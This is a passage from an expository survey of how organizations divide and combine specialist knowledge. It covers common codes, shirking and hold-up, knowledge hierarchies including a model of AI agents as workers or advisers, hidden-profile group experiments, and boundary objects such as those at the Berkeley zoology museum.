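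Suppose each customer has one of three problems, and there are only two words to describe them. In one department, 80 percent of customers have problem A, and 10 percent each have B and C. If A has its own word and the other two share one, the engineer has to consider 1.2 problems per customer on average. In another department, 80 percent have problem C, and 10 percent each have A and B. If C has its own word there, the average is again 1.2. If the two departments are the same size and adopt a common code, A and C each account for 45 percent of customers, but only one of them can have its own word. The average rises to 1.55. The departments can now understand each other, but communication within at least one of them is less precise.

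Whether a common code is worthwhile depends on how much the departments gain from working together and how similar their problems are. They can also keep their own codes and hire a translator, usually a manager. This can be best when imprecise messages are fairly costly but the gains from cooperation are still large. The model covers only two departments, but the problem should get worse as more specialties join, because a common code has to cover more kinds of problems with the same number of words, and separate codes require more translation.

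In the model, people should never share some words and keep others for their own group, because each special word uses up part of what the engineer can learn. Crémer and colleagues admit that this result is too strong, since some people can learn more words than others. Their best example of a successful common code is the Broad Institute, a genomics research center in Massachusetts. Its scientists and engineers could not understand one another's terms, so in 2002–2003 it adopted a common language based on statistical process control. Coordination improved and managers spent less time on it. This account rests on an interview with the institute's director of sequencing operations, who may have judged the change too favorably.

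### Shirking and hold-up

All of these difficulties would arise even among people who wanted the same thing, but specialists may also have different interests. The economist Bengt Holmström analyzed one such conflict in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). When people produce something together, it is often hard to tell how much each contributed, so they have to share the proceeds. Suppose an extra hour of work would add $100 to the team's income, and the person who could do it values that hour at $20. In a team of four that shares equally, she would receive $25 and would do the work. In a team of ten, she would receive only $10 and would not do it, even though the work would leave the team as a whole $80 better off. The problem grows with the number of members, even if they don't need to communicate with one another.

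Specialists can also exploit others' dependence on them. In the hold-up problem, someone invests in skills or equipment useful only to one partner, and that partner then demands better terms. A finer division of labor creates more people who can stop a project by withholding their part. Suppose a product is worth $200,000, and an engineer must first spend $60,000 on training that is useless for anything else. If she and two other indispensable specialists later split the proceeds equally, she receives about $67,000, which covers the cost of her training. If there are five such specialists, each receives $40,000, and she will not train unless the group can commit in advance to giving her a larger share.

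Langlois thinks economists have paid too much attention to opportunism over specialized assets. In his view, ordinary expenses such as handling, inspection and brokerage matter at least as much, and probably far more, in determining what firms do for themselves. But he is discussing the boundary between firms and markets, and shirking can be a problem in both.

### Divided interests and divided information

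Garicano and Prat separate incentive problems, which arise because people pursue different goals, from the costs of communicating and thinking, which remain even when everyone shares a goal. Better contracts mainly help with conflicting goals, while a common vocabulary helps people understand one another but doesn't give them a reason to work harder.

Missing information and conflicting interests can make each other worse. When people can't see how hard others work, a contract can't reward effort directly, so shirking is much harder to prevent. Conflicting interests can also stop information from spreading. Garicano and Prat describe a model by Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek in which two managers each know the conditions in their own division and care more about its profits than the other's. Nobody can check what they report, so they have reason to distort it. It can then be better to let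 them make their own decisions, even when coordination matters, because managers who need to coordinate with each other have more reason to be truthful.

*Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) discusses two explanations for lower productivity in larger software teams. People may be less motivated in a group, or they may spend more time coordinating. These two costs are hard to distinguish from output alone. An earlier study by Scholtes and colleagues examined which programmers edited the same code, and pointed to growing coordination work as one cause. This is better evidence of coordination costs than a count of output per person, but it does not rule out weaker motivation as another cause.

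## Hierarchies that pass hard problems to experts

Coordination takes less effort when most people can do their work without asking anyone. In a clinic, nurses can treat common complaints and call a doctor only for the rest. Such a clinic is a knowledge hierarchy, an organization in which workers solve common problems and pass rarer ones up to experts. Garicano (2000) showed in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* that this is a natural way to divide knowledge when it is hard to match problems with the people who can solve them.

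If people could always tell what kind of problem they had, they would not need a hierarchy. They could go straight to the right specialist, as someone with a faulty socket calls an electrician. But a nurse may not be able to tell what kind of problem a patient has or who could solve it, so she tries to solve it herself first and, if she can't, asks someone who knows more.

### Workers, questions and experts

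*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) sets out a simple two-level version of the model. It ranks problems from the most common to the rarest. Learning costs money in proportion to the range of problems a person learns to solve. Workers learn the most common problems, up to some cutoff, and experts learn all of them. A worker can solve a share F of the problems alone.

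Workers should learn to solve the common problems so that they ask experts fewer questions. Suppose a worker has learned to solve a problem that comes up once a year but has to ask an expert about one that comes up every day. If both take the same effort to learn, learning the daily problem instead would save the expert hundreds of interruptions a year.

Each question takes up some of an expert's time, even if the expert turns out not to know the answer. Let the time that a worker spends on one problem be the unit, and let h be the part of it that a question costs the expert. In one unit of time an expert can deal with 1/h questions, and each worker asks 1 − F questions on average. One expert can therefore support

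1 / (h·(1 − F))

workers. If h is 0.2 and workers solve 80 percent of problems alone, the expert can take five questions while each worker asks a fifth of a question, which makes 25 workers per expert.

Each worker then needs 4 percent of an expert's time, whether the firm has 25 workers or 2,500. In the Becker–Murphy model, the coordination cost per member rises with the size of the team, but here it doesn't because workers never have to deal with one another. The helping cost therefore doesn't limit the size of the organization, only how little the workers can know.

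Garicano's full model allows more than two levels. A thousand workers with the same h and F would pass up 200 questions per unit of time and keep 40 experts busy. If those experts could answer three quarters of the questions, they would pass the other 50 to a third level, which would need ten people. Each of those 50 questions takes up time at both expert levels, so an extra level is worthwhile only if the people below it can answer most of the questions they receive.

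### Cheaper communication and cheaper learning

A firm has to decide how much its workers should learn. Suppose a help desk worker meets a certain fault twice a month, and each time an expert whose time costs $60 an hour spends an hour explaining the fix. Teaching the worker to fix it would save $120 a month, so training is worthwhile if it costs the equivalent of $90 a month. If screen sharing cuts each explanation to half an hour, training would save only $60 a month, and the worker should keep asking. If a searchable manual then lowers the cost of learning to $50 a month, she should learn the fix after all.

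Workers at the bottom thus know less when communication becomes easier and more when learning becomes easier. Bloom and colleagues illustrate this with two occupations. Ambassadors once had the authority to decide on war and peace because they could not easily consult their governments. Now that they can, they rarely make major decisions. Nurses, by contrast, can now diagnose many complaints that once required a doctor, because they have better access to medical information.

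The effect on the number of workers per expert is less clear. If h falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and workers respond by learning less, so that F falls from 0.8 to 0.7, an expert can support about 33 workers instead of 25. If F fell to 0.5, the expert could support only 20, because the extra questions would take up more time than was saved on each. Easier learning clearly raises the number. If F rises to 0.9 while h stays at 0.2, it doubles from 25 to 50.

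In Garicano's model, people at the bottom of the hierarchy rely less on specialists when knowledge becomes easier to acquire, as with Becker and Murphy's home medical guide. They rely on specialists more when communication becomes easier, as can also happen in the Becker–Murphy model.

### People of unequal ability

In the simple version, anyone could have become an expert. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's *Inequality and the Organization of Knowledge* (2004) instead assumes that people differ in what they know, and finds that the best managers should work with the best workers. With h at 0.2, a manager can support ten workers who solve half their problems, or 25 who solve 80 percent. Suppose one manager can solve an additional 5 percent of all problems compared with another. Her extra knowledge adds half a unit of output with the ten weaker workers and 1.25 units with the 25 stronger ones,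 so she is worth more to the stronger team.

Easier communication also changes how pay is distributed. In one of their numerical exercises, when h falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the ratio of the highest pay to the lowest falls from 3.13 to 1.23 among workers but rises from 1.25 to 5.04 among managers. A worker's knowledge is valuable in a team mainly because it saves the manager's time, and it saves less when each question is quick to answer. The best managers gain because they can each support a larger team.

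In *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (2005), Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg model people who choose how much to learn, at a cost that depends on their ability. Cheaper communication again makes workers more equal and widens the gap between them and top managers. Cheaper access to knowledge leads people at every level to solve more problems themselves and increases inequality within each level. The same allocation of problems can arise inside a firm, in a market where people pay consultants for advice, or in one where they sell the problems they cannot solve. The theory therefore explains who passes problems to whom, but not whether they work for the same employer.

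In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) use this theory to explain American wages. Since the late 1980s the gap between high and middle earners has grown markedly, while the gap between middle and low earners has narrowed slightly. The theory predicts this pattern when communication gets cheaper, but other economists attribute it to computers taking over routine tasks in middle-paying jobs. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg consider the two explanations compatible. Evidence on organizations themselves is a better test of the theory, and the paper cites a study of American law firms in which more knowledgeable managers led larger teams.

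### A test in factories

Bloom and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of technology have opposite effects. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers in manufacturing firms and asked how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also asked how much control workers had over their pace and tasks. The managers did not know that anyone was scoring their answers, and the interviewers did not know how well the firms were doing. Bloom and colleagues matched about 1,000 of the firms, in the United States and seven European countries, with a commercial database of the technology they used.

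They used enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which brings a firm's data on orders, stocks, machines and staff into one system, to represent easier access to information for managers. Computer-aided design and manufacturing tools represented the same for production workers. Intranets, measured by the data lines between a firm's sites, represented easier communication.

The estimates mostly had the signs the theory predicts. In a regression that included both technologies, plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with ERP (standard error 0.085) and about 0.19 less in firms with an intranet (standard error 0.096). The intranet estimate is borderline significant. Workers with design and manufacturing tools had more control over their work, and their managers had more people reporting to them. Workers in firms with intranets had less control, but not significantly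 so.

These effects are modest. Bloom and colleagues calculate that a 60 percent increase in ERP would raise plant managers' autonomy by 0.038 standard deviations. They call this substantial because the share of graduates would have to rise by 38 percent to have the same effect, but this may only mean that education also has little to do with autonomy.

The two technologies' opposite effects on plant managers' autonomy are the strongest part of the evidence, because rival theories do not easily explain them. Both technologies should have increased autonomy if they mainly helped plants coordinate directly with one another, as in theories like that of Crémer and colleagues, and both should have reduced it if they mainly gave headquarters better information about the plants. Bloom and colleagues also looked for stronger effects in firms with greater coordination needs, such as multinationals,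 and found none.

It is harder to show that the technology caused the differences. A firm that already trusts its plant managers might be more inclined to buy ERP for them. Bloom and colleagues therefore estimated the effect using firms' distance from Walldorf, Germany, where the leading ERP supplier, SAP, has its headquarters. Firms farther away were less likely to have ERP, presumably for reasons unrelated to how they treated their managers. The estimated effect of SAP's software is about 1.8 standard deviations, with a standard error of 1.0. The estimate's direction supports the theory, but it is about nine times the simple estimate for ERP in general and too imprecise to indicate the size of the effect.

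The survey also measured who was allowed to make decisions, which is not quite the same as who knew how to make them. For example, headquarters might take decisions away from a plant manager because an intranet makes him easier to monitor, even if he knows as much as before.

### AI as a worker or an expert

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds artificial intelligence to this model. People range from those who can solve no problems to those who can solve all of them, and a firm has at most two levels. Firms can rent AI agents, which all have the same fixed knowledge. An autonomous agent can do anything a person with that knowledge can, including taking on work of its own, while a non-autonomous agent can only give advice.

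The effect of autonomous AI on people's jobs depends on how much the AI knows. Ide and Talamàs call AI basic if it knows about as much as a human worker, and advanced if it knows as much as a human expert. With basic AI, the best experts switch from supervising human workers to supervising AI agents, and some of the better workers become experts in their place. The remaining workers then take their questions to someone less knowledgeable than before. With advanced AI, some of the weaker human experts go back to routine work, and the least knowledgeable people take their questions to AI.

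Ide and Talamàs illustrate the model with h = 0.5 and people spread evenly over the range of knowledge. Their basic AI can solve 42.5 percent of problems, and their advanced AI can solve 85 percent. Solving the model for these values gives the following incomes, where 1 is the value of one solved problem.

| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
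| Basic AI, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Basic AI, advice only | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced AI, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI, advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 |

The least knowledgeable person does best when AI can only give advice, because the advice is free and AI doesn't compete for routine work. The most knowledgeable person does best when AI is autonomous. With h at 0.5, she can answer two questions per unit of time, and each answer solves a problem that AI could not. AI agents cost only what they would produce on their own, so she keeps the value of both answers. Total output is also higher with autonomous AI, because some computing power goes unused when AI can only advise.

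These results depend on computing power being so plentiful that people can't supervise all the available agents. Some agents must then work alone, which keeps the price of an agent down to what it can produce by itself. If there were so much computing power that the economy ran out of work to do, everyone who knew less than the AI would be unemployed. The results also depend on AI knowing less than the best humans. If it could solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people would lose from it as well.

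Ide and Talamàs argue that their model reconciles conflicting evidence. In one study they cite, an AI assistant for customer support helped the less skilled staff most, as the model predicts for AI that only gives advice. In another, firms advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, as the model predicts for basic autonomous AI. The customer support study fits the model better. The first ChatGPT answered questions and could do little work on its own, so it is odd to treat it as autonomous, and employers may have changed their hiring plans for other reasons.

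The model also takes people's knowledge as given, although junior staff learn much of their trade from the routine work that AI might take over. Ide's later paper, *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), addresses how knowledge passes between generations.

For copies of a single AI model, the most relevant result is that a firm never uses AI at both levels. Every AI agent can solve exactly the same problems, so one that is stuck gains nothing by asking another. This follows from the economic model's use of a single number to describe what an agent knows. Two copies that have read different documents could still help each other, but the economic model can't represent that.

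### Problems that nobody can hand over

Some laboratory work fits a knowledge hierarchy well. For example, a technician who can't get a microscope to focus can ask a colleague who has seen the fault before. Much research fits less well, because workers in such a hierarchy must be able to recognize a problem and hand over all of it.

In the model, an attempt either succeeds or visibly fails, so workers always know when to ask for help. But a biologist who chooses the wrong statistical test still gets a result. If the result looks reasonable, she won't know that she needs to consult a statistician.

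The model also assumes that one person can solve any solvable problem alone. In the model, experts know everything that workers know and more, and a problem that the top expert cannot solve stays unsolved. But a question about a new drug may need both a chemist and a statistician, each of whom knows things the other does not. Passing the question back and forth will not answer it. They have to work on it together, and the model includes no cost for joint work because it never requires any.

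Even when one expert could solve a research problem, explaining it to her may take too long. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg note that nobody would join a hierarchy if h were 1 or more, because answering a question would then take an expert at least as long as taking on a problem of her own. A question about a microscope takes a few minutes, but to get help with an unexpected result, a researcher may first have to explain months of work, including what she has already ruled out.

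Finally, people can divide problems into common and rare ones only if they know roughly how often each will come up. At the start of a new line of research they don't, and there may be no expert to ask. Once many laboratories use the same technique, its usual faults become familiar, and technicians can learn to deal with most of them.

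## Firms as a means of combining specialist knowledge

In *Toward a knowledge-based theory of the firm* (1996), the management scholar Robert Grant argued that firms exist to combine what different people know. He assumed that knowledge resides in individuals and that making almost anything takes more kinds of it than one person has, as when a question about a drug needs both a chemist and a statistician.

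Suppose a company makes blood sugar meters for people with diabetes. A chemist develops the test strip, an electronics engineer designs the circuit that measures the current from the strip, a programmer writes the software that converts the current into a reading, and a doctor decides how accurate the readings must be. Teaching each of them the other three fields would undo the saving in training that comes from specializing. The company needs a way to use what each specialist knows without making the others learn it.

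### Four ways to combine knowledge

Grant describes four ways for a firm to do this, beginning with rules and directives. The chemist knows that heat and damp spoil the enzyme in the strip. She could teach the packers enzyme chemistry, but it takes much less effort to tell them to seal every tub within ten minutes and store it below 30 degrees. The packers can then act on her knowledge without having it. But a rule usually comes without the reasoning behind it. If the dehumidifier in the packing room breaks down, ten minutes may be too long, and the packers can't know that. Some knowledge can't be put into a rule at all. The chemist may recognize a bad coating by sight but be unable to say what she sees. Such knowledge is called tacit, as opposed to explicit knowledge, which people can write down.

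Sequencing means arranging the work so that specialists do their parts one after another. The chemist finishes the strip and gives the engineer a table showing how much current it produces at each level of blood sugar. The engineer designs the circuit and passes its specifications to the programmer. Each needs only the previous person's results, so they hardly have to talk. This works as long as no later stage reveals a problem with an earlier one. If the engineer finds that the current is too weak to measure with a cheap circuit, the chemist has to start again, and months of her work may be lost.

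A routine is a pattern of joint work that people have practiced until they need few instructions to carry it out. When customers complain about a batch of strips, the laboratory tests samples, the warehouse stops shipments and the doctor drafts a warning, each taking cues from the others. A surgical team works similarly. Routines can handle more complicated interactions than a rulebook and allow for some variation, but people need many repetitions to learn them, and they are least useful when something happens for the first time.

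The fourth mechanism is group problem solving, in which the specialists meet and talk. Suppose the meter gives wrong readings for a few patients and nobody knows why. The cause might be the strip, the circuit, the program, or a drug that those patients take. No rule covers the case, and the specialists have no sensible order in which to work on it. Discussion takes more time than the other three mechanisms because it occupies all the specialists at once and each must explain things the others don't know. Grant therefore expects firms to rely on the other three where they can and to save meetings for unusual, complex and important problems.

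The same reasoning applies to who should make decisions. A manager can set prices from sales figures because little information is lost in reporting them to her. She can't easily judge a coating from the chemist's description, so the chemist should make decisions about it. Managers in Garicano's hierarchy know more than the people below them, while Grant's managers often know less about the matter being decided.

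### What everyone has to know

All four methods depend on common knowledge, in Grant's sense of knowledge that members of an organization share. It includes a language, basic concepts, familiarity with the same software, and some idea of who knows what. Even the rule about sealing tubs assumes that the packers and the chemist mean the same thing by "sealed." People gain from combining their knowledge only if they know different things, but they can barely combine it if they have nothing in common. The time the chemist and engineer spend learning each other's terms also takes them away from their own fields. Drawings and forms that both can use reduce how much common knowledge they need, but they still need some.

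In *Prospering in dynamically-competitive environments* (1996), Grant judges a firm's ability to combine knowledge by its efficiency, scope and flexibility. Efficiency is how easily the firm can draw on what its specialists know. It improves when they have more in common, when they perform the same task often, and when the work is arranged so that they need to communicate less. Scope is the range of different kinds of knowledge the firm combines. A wide range can protect the firm from competitors. If a rival has an 80 percent chance of matching each kind, independently of the others, it has a 64 percent chance of matching two kinds but a 26 percent chance of matching six. Flexibility is how readily the firm can add new knowledge or rearrange what it has.

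These aims conflict. Each new specialty widens the scope but tends to reduce what everyone has in common, which makes combining their knowledge less efficient. Practice makes a routine efficient but hard to change. Strategy writers in the 1990s urged firms to become able to respond to almost anything, but Grant doubted they could easily do so. He saw a role for networks of firms when it is uncertain which knowledge future products will need. If the next meter may use light instead of a strip to measure blood sugar, the company might do better to work with an optics firm for a while than to hire a department of physicists.

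Grant's account of the costs is persuasive, though less exact than the models of Becker and Murphy or of Dessein and Santos. He gives no formula for when a routine is better than a meeting, and he declines to define knowledge beyond "that which is known."

### Where a firm's knowledge is

Part of the argument came from the economist Harold Demsetz, who observed in *The Theory of the Firm Revisited* (1988) that people need to use what other specialists know but would lose the gains from specialization if they had to learn it. They can take directions instead of being educated. Demsetz used this to explain where one firm ends and another begins. A firm should keep working on its product until buyers can use it without knowing how to make it. The meter company can buy its enzyme from outside because the chemist needs only a page of instructions to use it. The company would have trouble selling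 half-finished strips to a company with no chemist, because the buyer would need to know too much about them.

Demsetz described firms as repositories of specialized knowledge, whereas Grant holds that only individuals have knowledge and that firms apply it. Kogut and Zander (1992), in *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology*, go further than Demsetz. They think knowledge exists both in individuals and in the regular ways members of a group cooperate. If only individuals held knowledge, they argue, a firm could change what it can do simply by replacing its staff, but firms that try this find that new workers do not bring new organizational skills with them. For example, a rival that hires the meter company's chemist gets her knowledge of chemistry but not the way the laboratory, warehouse and doctor handle a recall.

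Grant could reply that every part of the recall routine is still in somebody's head. The warehouse manager knows when to stop shipments, the doctor knows when to start writing, and the routine is what happens when they all act on what they know. The disagreement seems to be mostly about words, but it has practical consequences. If much of what a firm can do depends on how its people work together, then hiring the best individual specialists won't produce a good team straight away, and losing half the staff at once will do far more damage than losing them one by one.

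Kogut and Zander also point out a paradox. A firm grows by reproducing what it does well in new places, but whatever makes this easier, such as writing manuals, also makes it easier for competitors to copy the firm. In *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities* (1995), Zander and Kogut tested part of this with data on Swedish innovations. Firms transferred a manufacturing process sooner when they could easily write it down or teach it. How quickly competitors imitated a process depended on other things, including whether the firm kept improving it, so the paradox may be less troublesome than it looks.

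### Could independent contractors do the same?

This does not fully explain why the specialists should work for the same firm. The chemist, engineer, programmer and doctor could each own their equipment, rent a building together, agree on a vocabulary and contract to follow one another's rules. They would then have all the common knowledge and routines that Grant describes without having an employer. Foss (1996), in *Knowledge-Based Approaches to the Theory of the Firm*, raised this kind of objection against Kogut and Zander, arguing that a theory can say little about why firms exist unless it includes opportunism or moral hazard, which lie behind hold-up and shirking. For example, whoever owns the patent on this strip could demand better terms from an engineer whose circuit works only with it.

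Kathleen Conner and C. K. Prahalad argue in *A Resource-Based Theory of the Firm* (1996) that differences in knowledge can outweigh opportunism. Even honest people disagree about what to do, because they know different things. An employee has agreed in advance to act on the manager's judgment, while independent contractors may have to renegotiate whenever one of them learns something new. Foss replied in *More Critical Comments on Knowledge-Based Theories of the Firm* (1996) that this argument equates the firm with the employment contract and overlooks who owns the assets. He also criticized Kogut and Zander for explaining firms by people's preference for working in them, which he did not consider an economic explanation.

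Foss is probably right that knowledge alone doesn't explain why firms exist, but he still thought it mattered. In *Capabilities and the Theory of the Firm* (1996), he complains that theories based on contracts reduce management to getting the incentives right and barely cover how firms learn. His example is Western companies that outsourced production to Japanese and South-East Asian suppliers. This cut costs in the short run, and a theory of contracts could easily justify it. According to critics of outsourcing, these companies then lost track of how the technology was developing and could no longer improve their own products, while some of the suppliers became their competitors.

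Foss also thought that the two kinds of theory could support each other. People who share a way of doing things can better judge whether a colleague is working properly, so common knowledge may reduce shirking as well as misunderstanding. Good incentives, in turn, encourage people to acquire knowledge that is useful only inside the firm. The division of labor depends less on whether the chemist and the engineer have the same employer than on the cost of coordinating their work. Grant's theory is more useful for understanding that cost than for explaining why firms exist.

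### Choosing the organization to fit the problem

In *A Knowledge-Based Theory of the Firm*, Nickerson and Zenger (2004) focus on producing new knowledge rather than using existing knowledge. They ask how much the parts of a problem depend on one another. Suppose the design of a meter involves ten choices, each with two options. If the choices don't affect one another, the designers can test one design and then change one thing at a time, keeping whatever works better, and finish in eleven trials. If every choice can affect every other, the best combination might be any of 1,024, and changing one thing at a time can easily lead to an inferior design that no single change would improve. The designers then do better to work out together which combinations are worth trying.

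A market suits problems whose parts interact little, because independent specialists can each improve their own part and prices reward them for it. When the parts interact somewhat, Nickerson and Zenger favor a hierarchy in which a manager decides what to try next. When the parts interact strongly, no manager knows enough to choose well, so they favor an organization in which the specialists share what they know and reach a consensus. This takes a lot of communication, which is wasted on simpler problems.

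Their theory incorporates much of Foss's objection, because it recognizes that self-interest affects how people search for solutions. A contractor may keep an insight private for fear that others will use it without paying, or steer the group toward designs that make her own skills more valuable. These dangers are greatest when people have to share the most knowledge, which is a reason to solve interdependent problems inside a firm. In practice, it is difficult to judge how much the parts of a problem interact before anyone has solved it, as someone must, and in research this is often one of the things people are trying to find out.

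### When groups fail to pool what they know

Grant, like Nickerson and Zenger, leaves the hardest problems to discussion. This assumes that people in a discussion will tell one another what they know. Suppose the four specialists have to choose between two enzyme suppliers. All four know both of supplier B's advantages. Supplier A has four advantages, but they are split among the specialists, who know one each. Everyone therefore comes to the meeting with two points in favor of B and one in favor of A. If they pooled their information, they would count four points for A and two for B. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile, because no member can recognize the best choice alone.

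Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first such experiment in 1985. Groups of four students read about three candidates for student body president and had to agree on one. One candidate clearly had more good points than the others. When every student read all the information, about two thirds of the students preferred this candidate before the discussion, and 83 percent of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided the information so that each student saw only a few of the best candidate's good points, although the four students together had all of them. About 18 percent of these groups chose the best candidate.

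Some of this follows from simple probability. Suppose each person has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any given fact that he or she knows. A fact known to only one member then has a 30 percent chance of coming up. A fact known to all four has a chance of

1 − 0.7⁴,

or about 76 percent. In a group of eight, this rises to 94 percent, while the fact that only one person knows stays at 30. Discussion therefore favors what everyone already knew, and more so in larger groups, even if nobody is holding anything back. People also tend to bring up facts that support the choice they arrived with.

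Later experiments have mostly confirmed the result. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the information. They mentioned far more of the shared facts than of the unshared ones, by about two standard deviations. Groups that mentioned more of the unshared facts made better decisions. Whether groups met in person or communicated by computer made no difference. Experiments with AI agents have since found a similar failure.

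Conflicting interests and specialized language did not cause the loss, because these students had no reason to mislead one another and all understood the facts they were given. Real specialists may face both problems as well. However, the experimenters divided the facts so that each member's share pointed to the wrong choice, and a company's information will rarely be divided so badly. Colleagues also know one another's fields, unlike strangers in a laboratory. In a later experiment by Stasser and colleagues, groups discussed more of the unshared facts when everyone knew which member was the expert on which candidate. This supports Grant's view that knowing who knows what is a valuable part of common knowledge.

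Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch's *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (2009) combined 72 studies to look for other conditions that help teams share information. Teams shared more when the discussion had a structure, when members cooperated, and when the problem had an answer that one member could demonstrate to the rest. They shared less when their members' knowledge overlapped less. This is a problem for specialization, because teams whose members know different things have the most to tell one another.

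Research on whole organizations is harder to summarize. In a 2019 review, *What Do We Know About Knowledge Integration*, Zahra, Neubaum and Hayton conclude that complex or tacit knowledge is harder to transfer and may be harder to combine. They also expect people to combine knowledge better when they deliberately create and share it than when they rely on habit. But they found that researchers disagree about what knowledge integration is. Some treat it as a process, which a manager could write down and prescribe, and others as an ability that a firm has to build up. Some measure its success by how fast firms develop products and others by how much firms grow, so their results are difficult to compare.

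## Sharing knowledge across disciplines and professions

Specialists from different fields often don't understand what they tell each other, unlike the students in the hidden-profile experiments, who understood every fact they heard. If a statistician tells a biologist that her sample is biased, she may take this as an accusation, when he means only that her traps catch some kinds of animal more easily than others. Repeating it won't help. Even once she understands him, she may resist the conclusion because she would lose a year's work. Wudaru and Prencipe (2026) note that people in teams with varied expertise often see the team's tasks and goals in different, incomplete and competing ways.

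Specialists who learn one another's fields give up much of what they gain by specializing, so it matters how little they need to learn to work together. Some successful collaborations have required surprisingly little learning.

### The Berkeley zoology museum

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) describes the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. Annie Alexander, a wealthy amateur naturalist, founded the museum in 1908 and paid for it. She wanted a record of California's wildlife, which she saw disappearing as settlement spread. Joseph Grinnell, the museum's first director, wanted to show how changes in the environment drive natural selection. Alexander took little interest in his theories, but she cared a great deal about how the museum preserved its specimens.

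The other participants had their own aims. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions, supported conservation and wanted to take part in serious science. University administrators wanted money and prestige to compete with the universities of the East. Trappers wanted to be paid. Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to get a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head. This broke the skull, which didn't matter to fur dealers, but the museum needed skulls as well as skins.

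Grinnell gave the collectors standard methods instead of trying to turn everyone involved into an evolutionary biologist. They had to record when and where they caught each animal, including the county and altitude, and number everything from one expedition in a single series. The rules had to be strict enough to make the records comparable and simple enough for someone camping in the wilderness to follow. One zoologist told Star and Griesemer that a specimen without a label "is just dead meat." Since nobody could know what later researchers would need, Grinnell also asked for full notes, even on matters that seemed unimportant.

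Suppose a collector traps a mouse at 6,000 feet and fills in the form. She has added to the record of California's wildlife, which may be all she wants. Grinnell can combine her form with hundreds of others to find where that kind of mouse's range ends. He can then compare this limit with maps of temperature, rainfall and other conditions to see which best matches it. The collector doesn't need to know about this analysis.

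Star and Griesemer call things like the specimens and forms boundary objects. Each group can adapt such an object to its own work, yet all of them recognize it as the same thing. The museum had four types:

- A repository is an ordered collection, such as a library or the museum itself, from which people can take what they need without having to agree on a purpose.
- An ideal type is a simplified description, such as that of a species. It fits no single animal exactly, but it is good enough for both collectors and theorists to use.
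- Coincident boundaries give people the same outline to fill in differently. The collectors' maps of California showed campsites and trails, while the biologists divided the same state into ecological "life zones."
- A standardized form, like the one the collectors completed, carries the same information from many places in the same order.

These objects reduce the number of agreements people have to reach, as an interface between groups of programmers does. Alexander, the scientists, the collectors, the administrators and the trappers formed ten pairs, and some of those pairs might never have agreed on what the museum was for. With a common collection, each party only had to accept the museum's rules.

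But the trappers never shared the museum's aims, and they helped for money, not because of any form or map. Star and Griesemer admit that they know much more about Alexander and Grinnell, whose papers are in the university's archives, than about the collectors and trappers. The cooperation may have looked less harmonious to the people who had to follow the rules.

### Trading between kinds of physicist

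The historian Peter Galison found a similar arrangement within physics, where theorists, experimenters and instrument makers differ in their training and in what they consider a good result. He compared them to peoples who trade with each other without agreeing on what the goods mean, and called the places where they cooperate trading zones. Such traders often develop a pidgin, a simplified language with just enough words to trade.

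During the Second World War, physicists and radio engineers worked together on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The physicist Julian Schwinger learned to express his calculations about electromagnetic fields as if they described simple electrical circuits, so the engineers could use his results in their designs without following the theory behind them.

People who use a pidgin also keep using their own language, a combination that Crémer and colleagues' model rules out. A pidgin probably worked for the physicists Galison studied because they needed to discuss only a small part of what each group knew.

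A pidgin shared by specialists can also grow into a full language, or creole, that newcomers learn as their own. Computer simulation began partly as a technique shared by physicists, mathematicians and statisticians working on nuclear weapons, and later became a career of its own. Collaboration between specialties can produce a new one, whose members then have to coordinate with the older ones.

### When is something a boundary object?

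Almost anything can mean different things to different people, and researchers have applied the term "boundary object" very widely. In 2010 Star complained that many of them had kept only the idea of flexible meaning and neglected how people go back and forth between a vague shared version and a precise version for their own work. At the museum, for example, everyone could agree to preserve "California," which Grinnell then turned into a map of life zones that only biologists needed to understand. Star also objected that the concept is not useful at every scale.

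The idea of boundary objects is also hard to test, because researchers usually identify the objects after a collaboration has succeeded. A drawing is called a boundary object only if it helped the engineers and the factory to cooperate. The Berkeley museum might have succeeded mainly because Alexander was rich and determined, and Star and Griesemer have no equally well-funded museum without the standard forms to compare it with. They call their discussion suggestive rather than conclusive. A proper test would name the objects before the work began and compare the results with those of similar groups that did without them.

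### Three kinds of boundary

The museum's collectors could work much as before, apart from some extra paperwork, but people who develop a product together often have to change their own part to suit someone else's. In *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries*, Carlile (2002) examined this through ethnography, closely observing people at work in four departments that depended on one another to create and manufacture a high-volume product.

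Carlile describes the knowledge in each department as localized, embedded and invested. It is localized because it concerns that department's own problems, and embedded because much of it lies in habits and ways of using tools. It is invested because people have worked hard to acquire it and have succeeded by using it. The learning that makes specialists more productive therefore also gives them a reason to resist any change that would make their knowledge less valuable.

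*Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (Carlile, 2004) distinguishes three boundaries between specialists, each harder to cross than the one before. Each requires a different kind of common knowledge, a term Grant also uses.

| Boundary | What people need in common | How they cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | A language | Transferring knowledge |
| Semantic | An understanding of what the words mean | Translating knowledge |
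| Pragmatic | Interests | Transforming knowledge |

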